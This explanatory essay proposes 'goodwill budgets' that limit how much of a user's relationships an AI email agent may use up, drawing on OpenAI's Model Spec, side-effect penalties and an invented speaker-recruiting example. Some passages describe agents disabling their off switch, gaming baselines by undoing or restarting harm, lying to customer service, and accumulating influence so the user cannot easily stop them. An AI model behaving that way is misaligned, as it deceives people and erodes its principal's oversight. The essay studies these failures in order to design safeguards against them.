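# Treating a person's social capital as a budget that an AI agent can spend

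## What an assistant uses up when it acts in someone's name

A goodwill budget is a proposed limit on how much of other people's patience and trust an AI agent may use while working for someone. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending an email or posting a comment, as well as answering questions. The principal, or user, is the person in whose name the agent acts. A recipient is anyone who receives what the agent sends or is affected by it.

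Someone who asks the same colleagues for a favour every week finds that they become slower to answer, and no bank statement or calendar records the change. The effort of asking used to limit such requests, because each one took time and perhaps caused some embarrassment, but an agent can make one in seconds. Such agents are no longer only for specialists. OpenAI has brought assistants called dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and a dot can work between conversations and use the apps a person has connected, as Tom's Guide explains in *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*.

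Social capital is the academic term for what a person can obtain through relationships and reputation, though scholars define it differently. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu meant the actual or potential resources that people can draw on because they belong to a lasting network whose members know and recognise one another. The sociologist James Coleman defined it by its function, as whatever in the relations among people helps them get things done, including the favours they owe one another, which he likened to credit slips. The political scientist Robert Putnam used the term for the networks among people and the norms of reciprocity and trustworthiness that grow out of them.

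The idea of a budget fits most easily with Coleman's account of social capital, in which a person who calls in a credit slip no longer has it. Putnam's account suggests a loss that wouldn't appear in any individual's budget. If thousands of agents send polite requests on behalf of thousands of principals, people may become slower to answer anyone.

One email from an agent leaves much of the principal's social capital unchanged. The part it can change is goodwill, which is the recipient's readiness to help, believe or excuse the principal. Reputation is what people believe about the principal from what others tell them, and those people may never have met the principal. A principal who has annoyed one colleague can try to repair the goodwill by apologising, but once that colleague has told others in the office, the principal may not know who has heard the story.

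### Five ways a message uses goodwill

An agent most plainly uses up a person's social capital by asking for things too often. Every request gives the recipient something to read and decide, and saying no to a friend is unpleasant. Each message may be reasonable on its own, so an agent that judges them one at a time won't notice that there are too many. It needs to keep a running total, and if the principal has two agents, such as one for work mail and one for the school committee, the total needs to cover both.

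A single message to the wrong person can do the damage. Tom's Guide warns that even a well-written email can cause trouble if it goes to the wrong person or at the wrong time, and that a dot may notice someone waiting for a reply without grasping the nuances of the relationship. A principal may know that a former manager still resents them for resigning, but little of that is in the inbox, where an agent could find it. Strangers have no history with the principal to help them interpret a clumsy request, and agents in the AI Village, a public experiment, have already emailed people who never asked to hear from them.

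A false statement by an assistant can make the recipient less willing to believe the principal. OpenAI gives an example in the current Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, and the French technology site Clubic retells it in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family; it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. The lie might well have worked and saved the user money immediately, while the damage to the user's credibility would have appeared only if somebody checked.

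A disclosure can use up goodwill even when it is true. In another example that Clubic reports, a user has mentioned a pregnancy to ChatGPT in one conversation and later asks it to write to colleagues about changing the restaurant. The email should mention only dietary restrictions. A message can also use up the trust of someone who doesn't read it. In a companion case, ChatGPT drafts an invitation to ramen and mini-golf for the birthday of Leo, a friend of the user who has recently stopped drinking, and doesn't mention his sobriety. If it had explained the choice of venue, the user would have lost goodwill with Leo, though the guests might have thought nothing of it.

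An agent can also commit its principal to something. Tom's Guide gives the example of a dot negotiating a lower internet bill, where the user might welcome a draft message to the provider but would not want the dot to threaten cancellation on its own. Among friends and colleagues the stakes are usually smaller, but the principal must still either keep a promise the agent made or break it and look unreliable.

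A cap on the number of messages bears mainly on asking too often. One invented bereavement fits under almost any cap.

### What present limits count

In September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI added two principles to the Model Spec for models that act in the world. One is that the model should stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, and the other is that it should control and communicate its side effects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare the arrangement to a consultant working for a client under a scope of work.

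In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) says that such a scope should specify which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects the user accepts, and when the assistant must stop and ask. Every scope needs a shutdown timer, and when it runs out, the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new scope. The same terms apply to any sub-agents. The assistant must stay within the scope even when going outside it seems to serve the user, though it can ask for a wider one. OpenAI also warns against making the scope so narrow that people confirm everything out of habit.

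OpenAI suggests recording the agreement in a semi-structured form so that a platform can check and enforce it. For instance, a ScopeOfAutonomy record could have the fields allowed_tools, latest_time, max_cost and tool_constraints, plus additional_details for free text. In the worked example, a business trip to London, the assistant tells the user its assumptions before it books anything. These include a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the reservations, both of which software can check without interpreting anything else about the trip.

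OpenAI lists sending emails as a side effect, alongside direct spending and deleting files, and elsewhere says an email may be difficult or impossible to reverse. The assistant should keep its actions in proportion to the objective and prefer those that least disrupt the user and non-users. It should also avoid "bad surprises", by which OpenAI means unexpected, durable harm that the user might not have intended to allow. A friend who grows distant after the fourth request in a month would fit that description well. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant may suggest ways to approach that person, but it must never message the peer on its own to settle the matter.

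The 2025 text covers other people in its principles, but the sample record has no field for them. A user has nowhere to enter how many people the agent may contact, how often it may contact the same person again, or who is off limits. A careful user could type such a rule into additional_details, but they would have to think of it beforehand, and the model would have to interpret it as free text.

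OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) classes the side-effect guidance as a decision rubric, a set of considerations that the model balances against finishing the task quickly and effectively. That seems reasonable for judgment calls, but it gives relationships softer protection than money. An agent that spends $4,001 on the London trip has broken its limit, while sending a twentieth email is at worst a misjudgment.

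It is not clear that later versions close the gap. OpenAI's updates of December 2025 and August 2026 dealt largely with teenage users, and its notes list no changes to scope or side effects, apart from unspecified small edits. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision of 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values, gave clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals, and added a principle on following relevant social norms. In 2025 the control of side effects was a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers can override. The October revision made it a user-level principle, which either can explicitly set aside.

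In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) regretted the demotion but passed on an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no functional difference. The change has some merit where goodwill is concerned, because people are ordinarily free to damage their own relationships. OpenAI takes a similar position on angry emails in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. The model can point out that the user might regret sending one, but it may not treat its prediction of that regret as a decision the user has already made.

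The principle on social norms comes closest to covering goodwill, since norms govern whom one may ask and how often, but it sets no amount. The numerical limits Clubic reports from the new version are the familiar $4,000 and 24 hours, and a $5,000 ceiling on recurring supplier invoices that the model may pay without asking. Neither Clubic nor Infobae mentions a field or a cap for relationships. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

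The product also protects money more firmly. According to Tom's Guide, purchases through ChatGPT Wallet require the user's approval and a biometric check, but for email the site advises users to write their own rule that no message goes out until they have approved its exact wording and recipients. On shopping, it advises that a $100 budget for a coffee maker sets a limit but doesn't give the dot permission to buy one. Nearly the same advice applies to goodwill, since a budget of ten requests to colleagues would be a limit and not a reason to send all ten.

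### Dana's five speakers

Dana, an imaginary organiser, needs five speakers for an event and has 60 people to ask. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Group | People | Chance that each accepts | Expected acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close colleagues | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Acquaintances | 30 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Strangers | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | | 12 |

Suppose Dana tells an agent to fill the five slots and gives no other instructions. Inviting the ten close colleagues would bring five acceptances on average, but there is about a 38 per cent chance of getting fewer than five. If the agent writes to all 60 people at once, and each decides independently, that risk drops to about 0.2 per cent. Sending the other 50 messages takes almost no effort, so an agent that measures success only by filled slots has every reason to write to everybody.

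On average, twelve people accept, so about seven of them have to be told that the place they accepted is gone. If Dana chose among the twelve at random, about three of those seven would be close colleagues, whose help Dana is most likely to want again. Another 48 people have to refuse or ignore a request. Twenty strangers receive invitations that yield one speaker on average. Writing all the invitations by hand, at ten minutes each, would have taken Dana ten hours, so Dana would probably have asked a few people and waited for their answers.

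A ScopeOfAutonomy record might not prevent this. Dana could allow the email tool, set latest_time to Friday and max_cost to $20, and all 60 invitations would go out within those limits. An agent that followed the side-effect guidance closely might well hold back, since 60 invitations are too many for five places. But that would depend on the agent's judgment, and Dana would have no figure to check it against.

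There are four main views of what to do about a case like Dana's. Some would count the loss of goodwill in the agent's objective, so that an invitation has to be worth more than the patience it uses up. Others would leave the objective alone and restrict the agent from outside, such as by capping its messages, adding checks before it writes to anyone new, or having a person approve its drafts. Critics of the whole idea object that goodwill is not a stock that requests run down, because a request can strengthen a friendship and a colleague may be hurt at not being asked. Others worry more that an agent will be so sparing of other people's patience that Dana ends up with three speakers and an afternoon of questions to answer.

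## The case for a goodwill budget in the objective

One way to keep Dana's agent from writing to all 60 people is to subtract the annoyance it causes from its score. The annoyance harms Dana even if the agent doesn't count it, but the agent will then act as if it were harmless.

### What the objective leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the general argument with a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The paper argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may do a lot of damage for a tiny advantage at its task. In Dana's case, the tiny advantage is the 0.05 of an expected speaker that the twentieth stranger adds.

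"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact, but this requires a definition of impact. A designer can penalise a specific side effect, such as breaking a vase, but there may be too many side effects to list. A goodwill budget covers only the loss of goodwill, so it doesn't need the general account of change in the world that impact measures such as attainable utility preservation try to supply. It also doesn't protect anything other than goodwill.

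Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized the argument as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. The attributes depend on a limited resource, so past a certain point, increasing one means reducing another. If the agent keeps improving its score and eventually settles in some state, every attribute omitted from the objective will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could still raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute to increase one that the objective includes.

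In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the objective because those are easier to measure. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. It ends up negative whichever two attributes they choose. If the neglected attribute can fall far enough and certain other conditions hold, the person's loss has no limit.

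Dana's situation is milder because the theorem concerns an agent that optimises without end, whereas Dana's list runs out after 60 invitations. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also remark that driving a neglected attribute to its minimum may not be a bad outcome. The argument still gives a reason to expect trouble as agents get better at their tasks, since a more capable agent could use up whatever patience the people on Dana's list have left to get more acceptances.

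### An account that other people keep

The idea that people build up and spend social standing is much older than email agents. To explain how leaders can both conform to a group's norms and change them, Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, proposed that members build up idiosyncrasy credit, a stock of favourable impressions in the minds of the others. In this account, someone who joins a group earns credit by conforming to its expectations and proving competent, and uses some of it with each later departure from those expectations. When the credit reaches zero, the group no longer regards the person as a member.

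Hollander's account is close to a goodwill budget, and several of its details carry over. People hold a separate balance in each group they belong to, so Dana might be in good standing at work but have little goodwill left on the school committee. How much goodwill a person loses depends on how serious the deviation is and how often it happens. Members may also deviate by mistake, by misreading what the group expects. An agent that knows Dana's colleagues only through an inbox will often misread what they expect.

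Other details of Hollander's theory make the budget hard to specify. Hollander suggested that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same behaviour, so the amount a request uses would depend on the person's current balance. Members also lose credit for breaking expectations, and a request that colleagues regard as normal breaks none. Dana's first invitation might then use no credit, and the fifth in a month a great deal. In Hollander's theory, leaders can even lose status by being cautious when the group wants something new from them.

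Hollander admitted that a single balance, which its owner knows and can draw on, only approximates reality. He defended this by saying that people behave as if they had one, and do the best they can with the information available. That may be enough for a theory of how people behave in groups. But an agent's designer has to enter an actual figure, and the 1958 paper describes mechanisms without giving any quantities.

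Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, gives a reason to count losses more heavily than gains in the account. In Slovic's research on nuclear energy, negative events affected people's reported trust much more than positive ones did. Slovic called the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create the asymmetry principle. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. The asymmetry may have limits, since established trust can survive bad news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's initial trust in the industry mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad.

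All of this evidence concerns trust in industries and the people who manage hazards, and a friend may be more forgiving than a survey respondent thinking about a reactor. If the asymmetry does hold between people, an agent can't assume that one good message cancels a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that a welcome message earns one unit of goodwill and an offensive one loses five. An agent that offends with one message in six would only break even.

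### A price, a cap and a balance that recovers

The simplest way to put goodwill into an objective is to charge a fixed price for it. The agent then maximises

expected acceptances − λ × units of goodwill used

where λ (lambda) is the number of acceptances that one unit of goodwill is worth. Each decision stands on its own: if a person accepts with probability p and the request uses c units, the agent asks whenever p is greater than λc.

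A hard cap leaves the acceptances alone and limits the total. The agent maximises

expected acceptances, subject to units of goodwill used ≤ B

where B is the budget. When requests follow one another and each changes the situation for the next, researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The agent knows the cap and plans around it, and the cap counts goodwill, so ten messages to strangers may use less of it than one message to a friend.

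LinkedIn has tried both a penalty and a cap on unsubscriptions from its marketing email, which here stand in for lost goodwill. *Neural Optimization with Adaptive Heuristics for Intelligent Marketing System* (Wei, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes the change. The old system scored each email by the predicted chance of a conversion, such as a free-trial sign-up, minus a fixed multiple of the predicted chance that the member would unsubscribe. It sent the top-scoring emails, up to a limit per member. The new system keeps a limit per member but maximises predicted long-term value under a cap on total expected unsubscriptions.

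In a randomised test, the new system raised estimated long-term value by 2.16 per cent over the old one, while unsubscriptions rose by 1.52 per cent and email volume by 8.44 per cent. When LinkedIn ran the old system with a similarly widened pool of recipients, volume rose by 9.42 per cent and unsubscriptions by 8.08 per cent, with no significant gain in value. The new system had better predictions of long-term value as well as a cap, so the improvement can't all be due to the cap, but the combination clearly used up less of members' tolerance per email. A cap on annoyance still lets an agent send more messages if it finds less annoying ones.

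*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, gives a similar formula for allocating notifications and states its limits. The formula adds up the effects of messages as if they were independent. It omits fatigue and any other effects that carry over from one message to the next, and it does not represent consent.

Giving each recipient a separate balance puts fatigue back into the model. In a simple version, each request reduces the recipient's balance by the goodwill it uses up, the balance grows by a set amount each week up to a ceiling, and the agent may not ask anyone whose balance is too low. Manshadi and Rodilitz (2020), in *Online Policies for Efficient Volunteer Crowdsourcing*, developed a related model for Food Rescue U.S., a platform whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to local agencies. Volunteers claim about 78 per cent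 of the trips before the day of the trip. For the rest, the platform notifies a few people to find one who will accept, and many of its sites contact the same volunteer at most once a week.

In the model, a notification makes a volunteer unresponsive for a while, whether or not the volunteer takes the trip. Asking today therefore means losing the chance to ask tomorrow, and the price of a request follows from that loss. Let J(t) be the number of trips that a volunteer who is responsive on day t will complete, on average, from then on. Asking on day t gives up J(t + 1) and gets back only the value of the volunteer from the day of recovery. The platform should ask when

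chance that this request saves the trip > J(t + 1) − average of J on the day of recovery

The right-hand side is the value of saving a volunteer for later, which differs between people and changes from day to day. It is high just before a trip that only this volunteer is likely to take, and it falls to zero on the last day of the planning period because no later trips remain.

Using data from three Food Rescue locations, Manshadi and Rodilitz simulated a policy built on this rule, and it clearly beat the usual practice of picking an eligible volunteer more or less at random. The policy also completed 24 per cent more trips when recovery took exactly seven days than when it took seven days on average. It therefore helps a lot to know when someone will be ready to hear from you again, but Dana's agent would usually have to guess. Many real relationships are also more fragile than those in the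 model, where everyone recovers eventually and pestering an unresponsive volunteer does no further harm.

The three versions have different flaws. A fixed penalty doesn't limit the total, so if Dana had 600 acquaintances who each passed the test, the agent would write to all 600. Under a cap, using goodwill carries no penalty until it runs out, so an agent with units left will use them for any gain, however small. A cap on the total also lets the agent repeatedly ask the one colleague who never refuses. A separate balance for each person prevents that, but someone has to know how fast each person's goodwill recovers.

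### Dana's 25 units

Suppose a request uses 3 units of goodwill with a close colleague, 1 with an acquaintance and 0.2 with a stranger, and Dana allows 25 units for the event. Like the acceptance rates, these figures are invented. Writing to all 60 people would use 64 units, so the agent has to choose whom to ask. It does best by starting with the group that yields the most expected acceptances per unit.

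| Group | Chance of acceptance | Units per request | Acceptances per unit | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | all 20 |
| Acquaintances | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 21 of 30 |
| Close colleagues | 0.5 | 3 | 0.17 | none of 10 |

Asking the strangers uses 4 units and yields one expected acceptance. The agent uses the other 21 units to ask 21 acquaintances, which yields another 4.2, for a total of 5.2. With one more unit, it could ask another acquaintance and gain 0.2 of an expected acceptance. This gain from one more unit is the budget's shadow price.

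The shadow price changes with the size of the budget. Each of the first 4 units adds 0.25 acceptances, each of the next 30 adds 0.2, and each of the 30 after that adds about 0.17. Beyond 64 units there is nobody left to ask, so the shadow price is zero. The shadow price is the slope of a graph of the best achievable result against the budget. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* interprets the multiplier λ the same way. Dana can use the shadow price to see how much a higher limit would add. At 25 units, five more would bring one more speaker on average.

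With the budget, the agent sends 41 invitations instead of 60 and leaves the close colleagues alone. Dana still might not like the plan, because the chance of getting fewer than five speakers is about 39 per cent, no better than if Dana had just written to the ten colleagues. The chance is this high because the objective counts average acceptances and gives no extra weight to filling the fifth slot.

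### When a price can replace a cap

It seems an agent could use a shadow price directly. Dana would replace the cap with a λ of 0.2, and the agent would judge each person separately. Notification systems do something similar. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) turns a cap on the total number of notifications into a single threshold for all users, and the system sends only the notifications whose predicted benefit is above it.

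If a plan has the highest score at a given penalty λ per unit of goodwill, it also brings the most acceptances possible under some cap on goodwill. Suppose the plan uses B units, and set the cap at B. Any other plan within the cap has the same penalty or a smaller one, so if it brought more acceptances it would have a higher score, which contradicts the assumption. This holds for any list of people and any pattern of goodwill use. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the method "fail-safe" in this sense, but adds that it will not necessarily find a solution to every problem.

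Dana's budget of 25 units is one of the cases where a per-unit penalty can't single out the right plan. At a penalty of 0.19, the agent asks all the strangers and all 30 acquaintances, which uses 34 units. At 0.21, it asks only the strangers and uses 4. At exactly 0.2, the benefit of asking an acquaintance equals the penalty, so asking 21 of them ties for the best score with asking none or all 30. Asking 21 uses the full 25 units, but only the cap selects that plan over the others.

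With a budget of 25.5 units, the extra half unit is too little to ask another acquaintance, so the agent does best to drop three strangers and ask one more acquaintance. That plan has 17 strangers and 22 acquaintances, uses 25.4 units and brings 5.25 expected acceptances. No price leads to it, because any price low enough to admit an acquaintance also admits all 20 strangers. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* shows that in yes-or-no problems the pricing method can produce the best plan only when that plan is an extreme point, roughly a corner, of the convex set that the problem defines.

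The same problem arises when an agent acts over time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions but otherwise prefers another region, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. If the reward for the two required regions is too low, the agent keeps returning to the one it prefers and falls short of the requirement. If the reward is too high, it settles in one of the required regions and never visits the other. At the value in between, every plan scores the same.

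They solve this by adjusting the penalty while the agent runs. For goodwill, the penalty on a request would rise whenever recent use is above the budget and fall when it is below. They prove that an agent following such a rule meets its requirements on average over the long run, with a result close to the best possible. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes a related rule for training, in which the penalty rises until the agent satisfies the cap. However, a long-run average gives friends only weak protection, because an agent could send thirty requests in March and none until the autumn and still stay within the budget on average.

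For a very large sender, a price and a cap have nearly the same effect. Wei and colleagues found that LinkedIn could reuse the shadow prices from an earlier run and keep 99 per cent of the value, provided the data had not shifted much. Adding or removing one recipient makes no difference among tens of millions. Dana has 60 people and one event, so no earlier run can supply a price, and a small error in the price adds or removes 30 invitations.

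### How far the plan depends on the costs

Now suppose a request to a close colleague uses 2 units instead of 3. A colleague then yields 0.25 acceptances per unit, the same as a stranger. The best plan is to ask all 10 colleagues, all 20 strangers and one acquaintance. This gives 6.2 expected acceptances and lowers the chance of getting fewer than five speakers to about 19 per cent. The shadow price is still 0.2, so Dana could not tell from it that the plan had changed.

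The switch comes at 2.5 units, where colleagues and acquaintances yield the same number of acceptances per unit. Whether a favour from a colleague uses up two or three times as much goodwill as one from an acquaintance therefore determines whether the agent contacts all of Dana's closest colleagues or none of them. Nobody has measured this ratio, and Hollander's theory suggests that it would vary with Dana's standing.

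Every stranger gets an invitation under both plans. Each of these invitations uses only 0.2 units because Dana has little to lose, as a stranger was not going to do Dana many favours anyway. If the agent could find 125 strangers who were as likely to accept, the best plan under this budget would be to spam them all, using all 25 units for 6.25 expected acceptances and writing to nobody Dana knows.

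Counting each email to a stranger as 0.3 units of goodwill instead of 0.2 is enough to prevent this. With the colleagues at 3 units again, the agent would write to 25 acquaintances and no strangers, for 5.0 expected acceptances. The twenty cold emails had been adding 0.2 more expected acceptances than the next best use of the same goodwill. But the higher figure is hard to justify by Dana's interests alone. Amodei and colleagues observed that avoiding side effects is a proxy for what we want, avoiding harm to other people's interests. A budget for Dana's goodwill counts a stranger's wasted time only to the extent that the stranger's annoyance affects Dana.

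Defenders of the budget can reply that an agent without one implicitly values goodwill at zero. That is too low for everyone the agent might ask, unless, as some critics hold, requests tend to strengthen relationships. Even a rough guess that a colleague's patience is worth more than a stranger's would guide the agent better.

This is a good reply to anyone who would leave goodwill out of the objective because it is hard to measure, but it supports a cap better than it supports a small penalty. With the original goodwill estimates, any penalty below about 0.17 acceptances per unit leaves the plan unchanged, and Dana's agent still writes to all 60 people. A cap of 25 units limits the agent even when the individual estimates are poor. The agent can also try several estimates before it sends anything. When the plan changes somewhere between 2 and 3 units, as it does here, the agent could show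 Dana both lists and ask which one looks right.

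## Impact measures applied to relationships

Dana's best plan depended on whether a favour from a close colleague uses 2 units of goodwill or 3, and nobody knows which. Impact measures are an attempt to do without such figures. The agent estimates how much an action would change what is possible afterwards and loses points in proportion, so the designer doesn't have to set a penalty for each kind of harm by hand. Researchers developed these measures for robots that might break things, and tested them mostly in gridworlds, small computer games played on a board of squares. An agent handling someone's email could just as easily make several of the mistakes seen in those tests.

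### What an action puts out of reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, scored the agent at each step by this rule:

task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The baseline is a state of the world to compare against, such as how things would be if the agent had done nothing, and β (beta) sets how much deviation from it matters. The paper compares an agent that breaks a vase in its path with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but the agent can go around the vase with only a short delay, whereas it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the agent avoids the vase and still makes the omelette. Dana's requests are more like the eggs, since nobody becomes a speaker without an invitation.

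The simplest measure of deviation is how easily the agent can get back to the baseline. This reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability fixes the problem by counting everything that has become harder to reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) is 1 if x and s are the same state. It falls as the number of steps from x to s grows, and it is 0 if the agent can never reach s from x. Because of the zero in the penalty formula, the agent loses points for states that became harder to reach but gains none for states that became easier to reach.

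Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a game where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. With the simple measure, the agent took that route whichever baseline the researchers chose. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

The formula needs a list of all the states the world could be in, and the researchers acknowledged that computing it exactly isn't practical beyond gridworlds. Nobody can list the possible states of a friendship either. Listing what one friend might do for another is easier, and the second method is closer to that approach.

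Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures changes in how well the agent could achieve various goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of extra goals in addition to its task. For each one, Q is how much the agent could achieve from then on if it made the best possible choices. The formula compares acting with doing nothing for one step:

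penalty = sum over the extra goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

score = task reward − λ × penalty / sum of Q(doing nothing)

The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units the designer uses to measure the goals. As before, λ sets the penalty's weight. When Turner and colleagues set λ above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the game and left the agent unable to achieve any of the extra goals.

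The extra goals don't have to include what the designer wants to protect. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and as few as five were enough. Their explanation is that goals overlap, so breaking an expensive machine gets in the way of almost anything one might do with it. This seems true of goodwill too. Dana can't know which favour will matter in three years, but a colleague who is tired of Dana will probably be slower to do any of them.

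"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" (AUP) compared several agents in five games. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch, but passed the other two tests. An AUP agent with a perfect model of each game passed all five. An agent using relative reachability passed three.

### A request and a thank-you note

Suppose Ruth, a close colleague of Dana's, could give Dana a reference, help her in an emergency or make a useful introduction. The invented figures below are the chances that Dana could get each of these from Ruth after the agent sends a pushy request, sends a thank-you note or does nothing.

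| Agent's action | Reference | Urgent help | Introduction | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pushy request | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Thank-you note | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

AUP adds up the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction, so a thank-you note to Ruth brings the same penalty as a pushy request. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty takes about 0.11 off the score for either message. The request has a 0.5 chance of bringing in a speaker, so it scores 0.39, while the note brings in nobody and scores −0.11. The agent therefore sends the request and skips the note.

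Turner and colleagues penalised increases in an agent's ability to pursue goals because a switched-off agent can't achieve anything, so avoiding the off switch raises its ability to pursue nearly every goal. If only decreases count, the agent can do this without penalty. In their tests, a decrease-only version of AUP passed the other four games but disabled the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same with decrease-only penalties when the baseline was an agent that never acts. They also noted that penalising all change makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

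A decrease-only penalty would let Dana's agent thank Ruth freely, but also build up influence without limit. The agent could flatter all 60 people on the list, do them small favours to call in later, or make itself the only one who knows what Dana has promised to whom. Each of these increases what the agent can obtain, and the last would make it hard for Dana to stop using the agent.

But an email agent's off switch doesn't have to depend on its objective, since the platform can cut off its access to the mailbox regardless of how the agent scores that outcome. If the platform does so reliably, a decrease-only penalty looks like the better choice for goodwill, because people maintain relationships largely through small kindnesses that the absolute penalty discourages. Excessive flattery would then need a separate limit.

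The table also assumes that the thank-you note can't wait, which is often true of thanks. Q assumes the best possible choices from then on, so if thanking Ruth next week would work just as well, the best plan for getting a reference would already include it, and sending the note today would barely change Q. With the discount of 0.996 per step that Turner and colleagues used, a one-step delay lowers the value of a 0.9 chance by less than 0.004.

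The same assumption makes AUP penalise damage only lightly if the agent could repair it. If a good apology would completely win Ruth back, the best plan after the pushy request includes that apology, and the request gets almost no penalty. But the agent may never apologise, because its task is to find speakers.

### When silence does the harm

Both methods need a baseline, and a poor one can make the agent behave badly even if the method measures change perfectly. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines: the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, and the state that would exist if it had skipped only its latest action.

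One test of impact measures used a conveyor belt carrying sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible and has nothing to do with the agent's task. Yet when the baseline was the starting state, agents using relative reachability or AUP took the dish off the belt to keep things as they were. People's lives also change without the agent's involvement. If Ruth plans to retire, she will soon be less able to introduce Dana to anyone, so an agent with this baseline would have a reason to talk her out of retiring.

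The second baseline failed in a game where the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which removed the deviation from the baseline. Similarly, an agent rewarded for reconciling Dana and Ruth after a quarrel could collect its reward and then start the quarrel again, because without its help they would still not be speaking.

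The third baseline, called stepwise inaction, avoided both problems. It counts each change once, when the agent causes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the change later. A designer wants this with vases, but undoing damage between people is often the decent thing to do. The preprint of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) compares the state at the start with the state at the finish, and points out the opposite risk that an agent might do harm and then just enough good to make up for it.

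The next table applies three versions of the penalty to Ruth. Each note again raises all three chances by 0.1.

| Version of the penalty | Pushy request | One note | Request, then two notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All change, step by step | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Decreases only, step by step | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Decreases only, start against finish | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, two thank-you notes fully offset the penalty for a pushy request, and an agent could do this routinely. If trust is easier to destroy than to create, as Slovic argued, real notes would not make up for such a request so easily. The middle row seems the most sensible, since it penalises the request once and doesn't penalise thanks. However, it gives the agent no reason to apologise unless Dana tells it to.

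Stepwise inaction has a more serious problem with relationships, because doing nothing can cause damage. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing. The baseline is therefore a crash, and the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

An unanswered message is a milder example. Suppose Ruth has asked Dana for advice. If the agent stays silent, the three chances fall to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. A curt reply leaves them at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, and a warm one keeps them at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Compared with silence, AUP's penalty is 0.3 for the curt reply and 0.5 for the warm one, so the agent minimizes its penalty by ignoring Ruth. A decrease-only penalty is zero in all three cases, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the warm reply to silence.

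For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline of following the road, but they say it is hard to define such baselines for every task. For Ruth, the baseline could be the reply Dana would normally send. The decrease-only penalty would then be 0.5 for silence, 0.2 for the curt reply and 0 for the warm one, which ranks the three options correctly. An agent might learn what is normal from Dana's sent mail, but if Dana has neglected Ruth for years, the agent would learn to neglect her too.

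*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a review of these methods, concludes that the baseline, the measure of deviation and the strength of the penalty are all hard to choose in practice. For relationships, the baseline may be the hardest, since people disagree about what they owe each other even when nobody has sent a message.

### What the recipient stands to lose

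AUP measures only what Dana could get from other people, so the twenty cold invitations to strangers remain almost free. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in the published version of *Be Considerate*, counted what other people could still achieve for themselves. Leaving aside a discount for time, their agent maximises

α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × value of the final state to others

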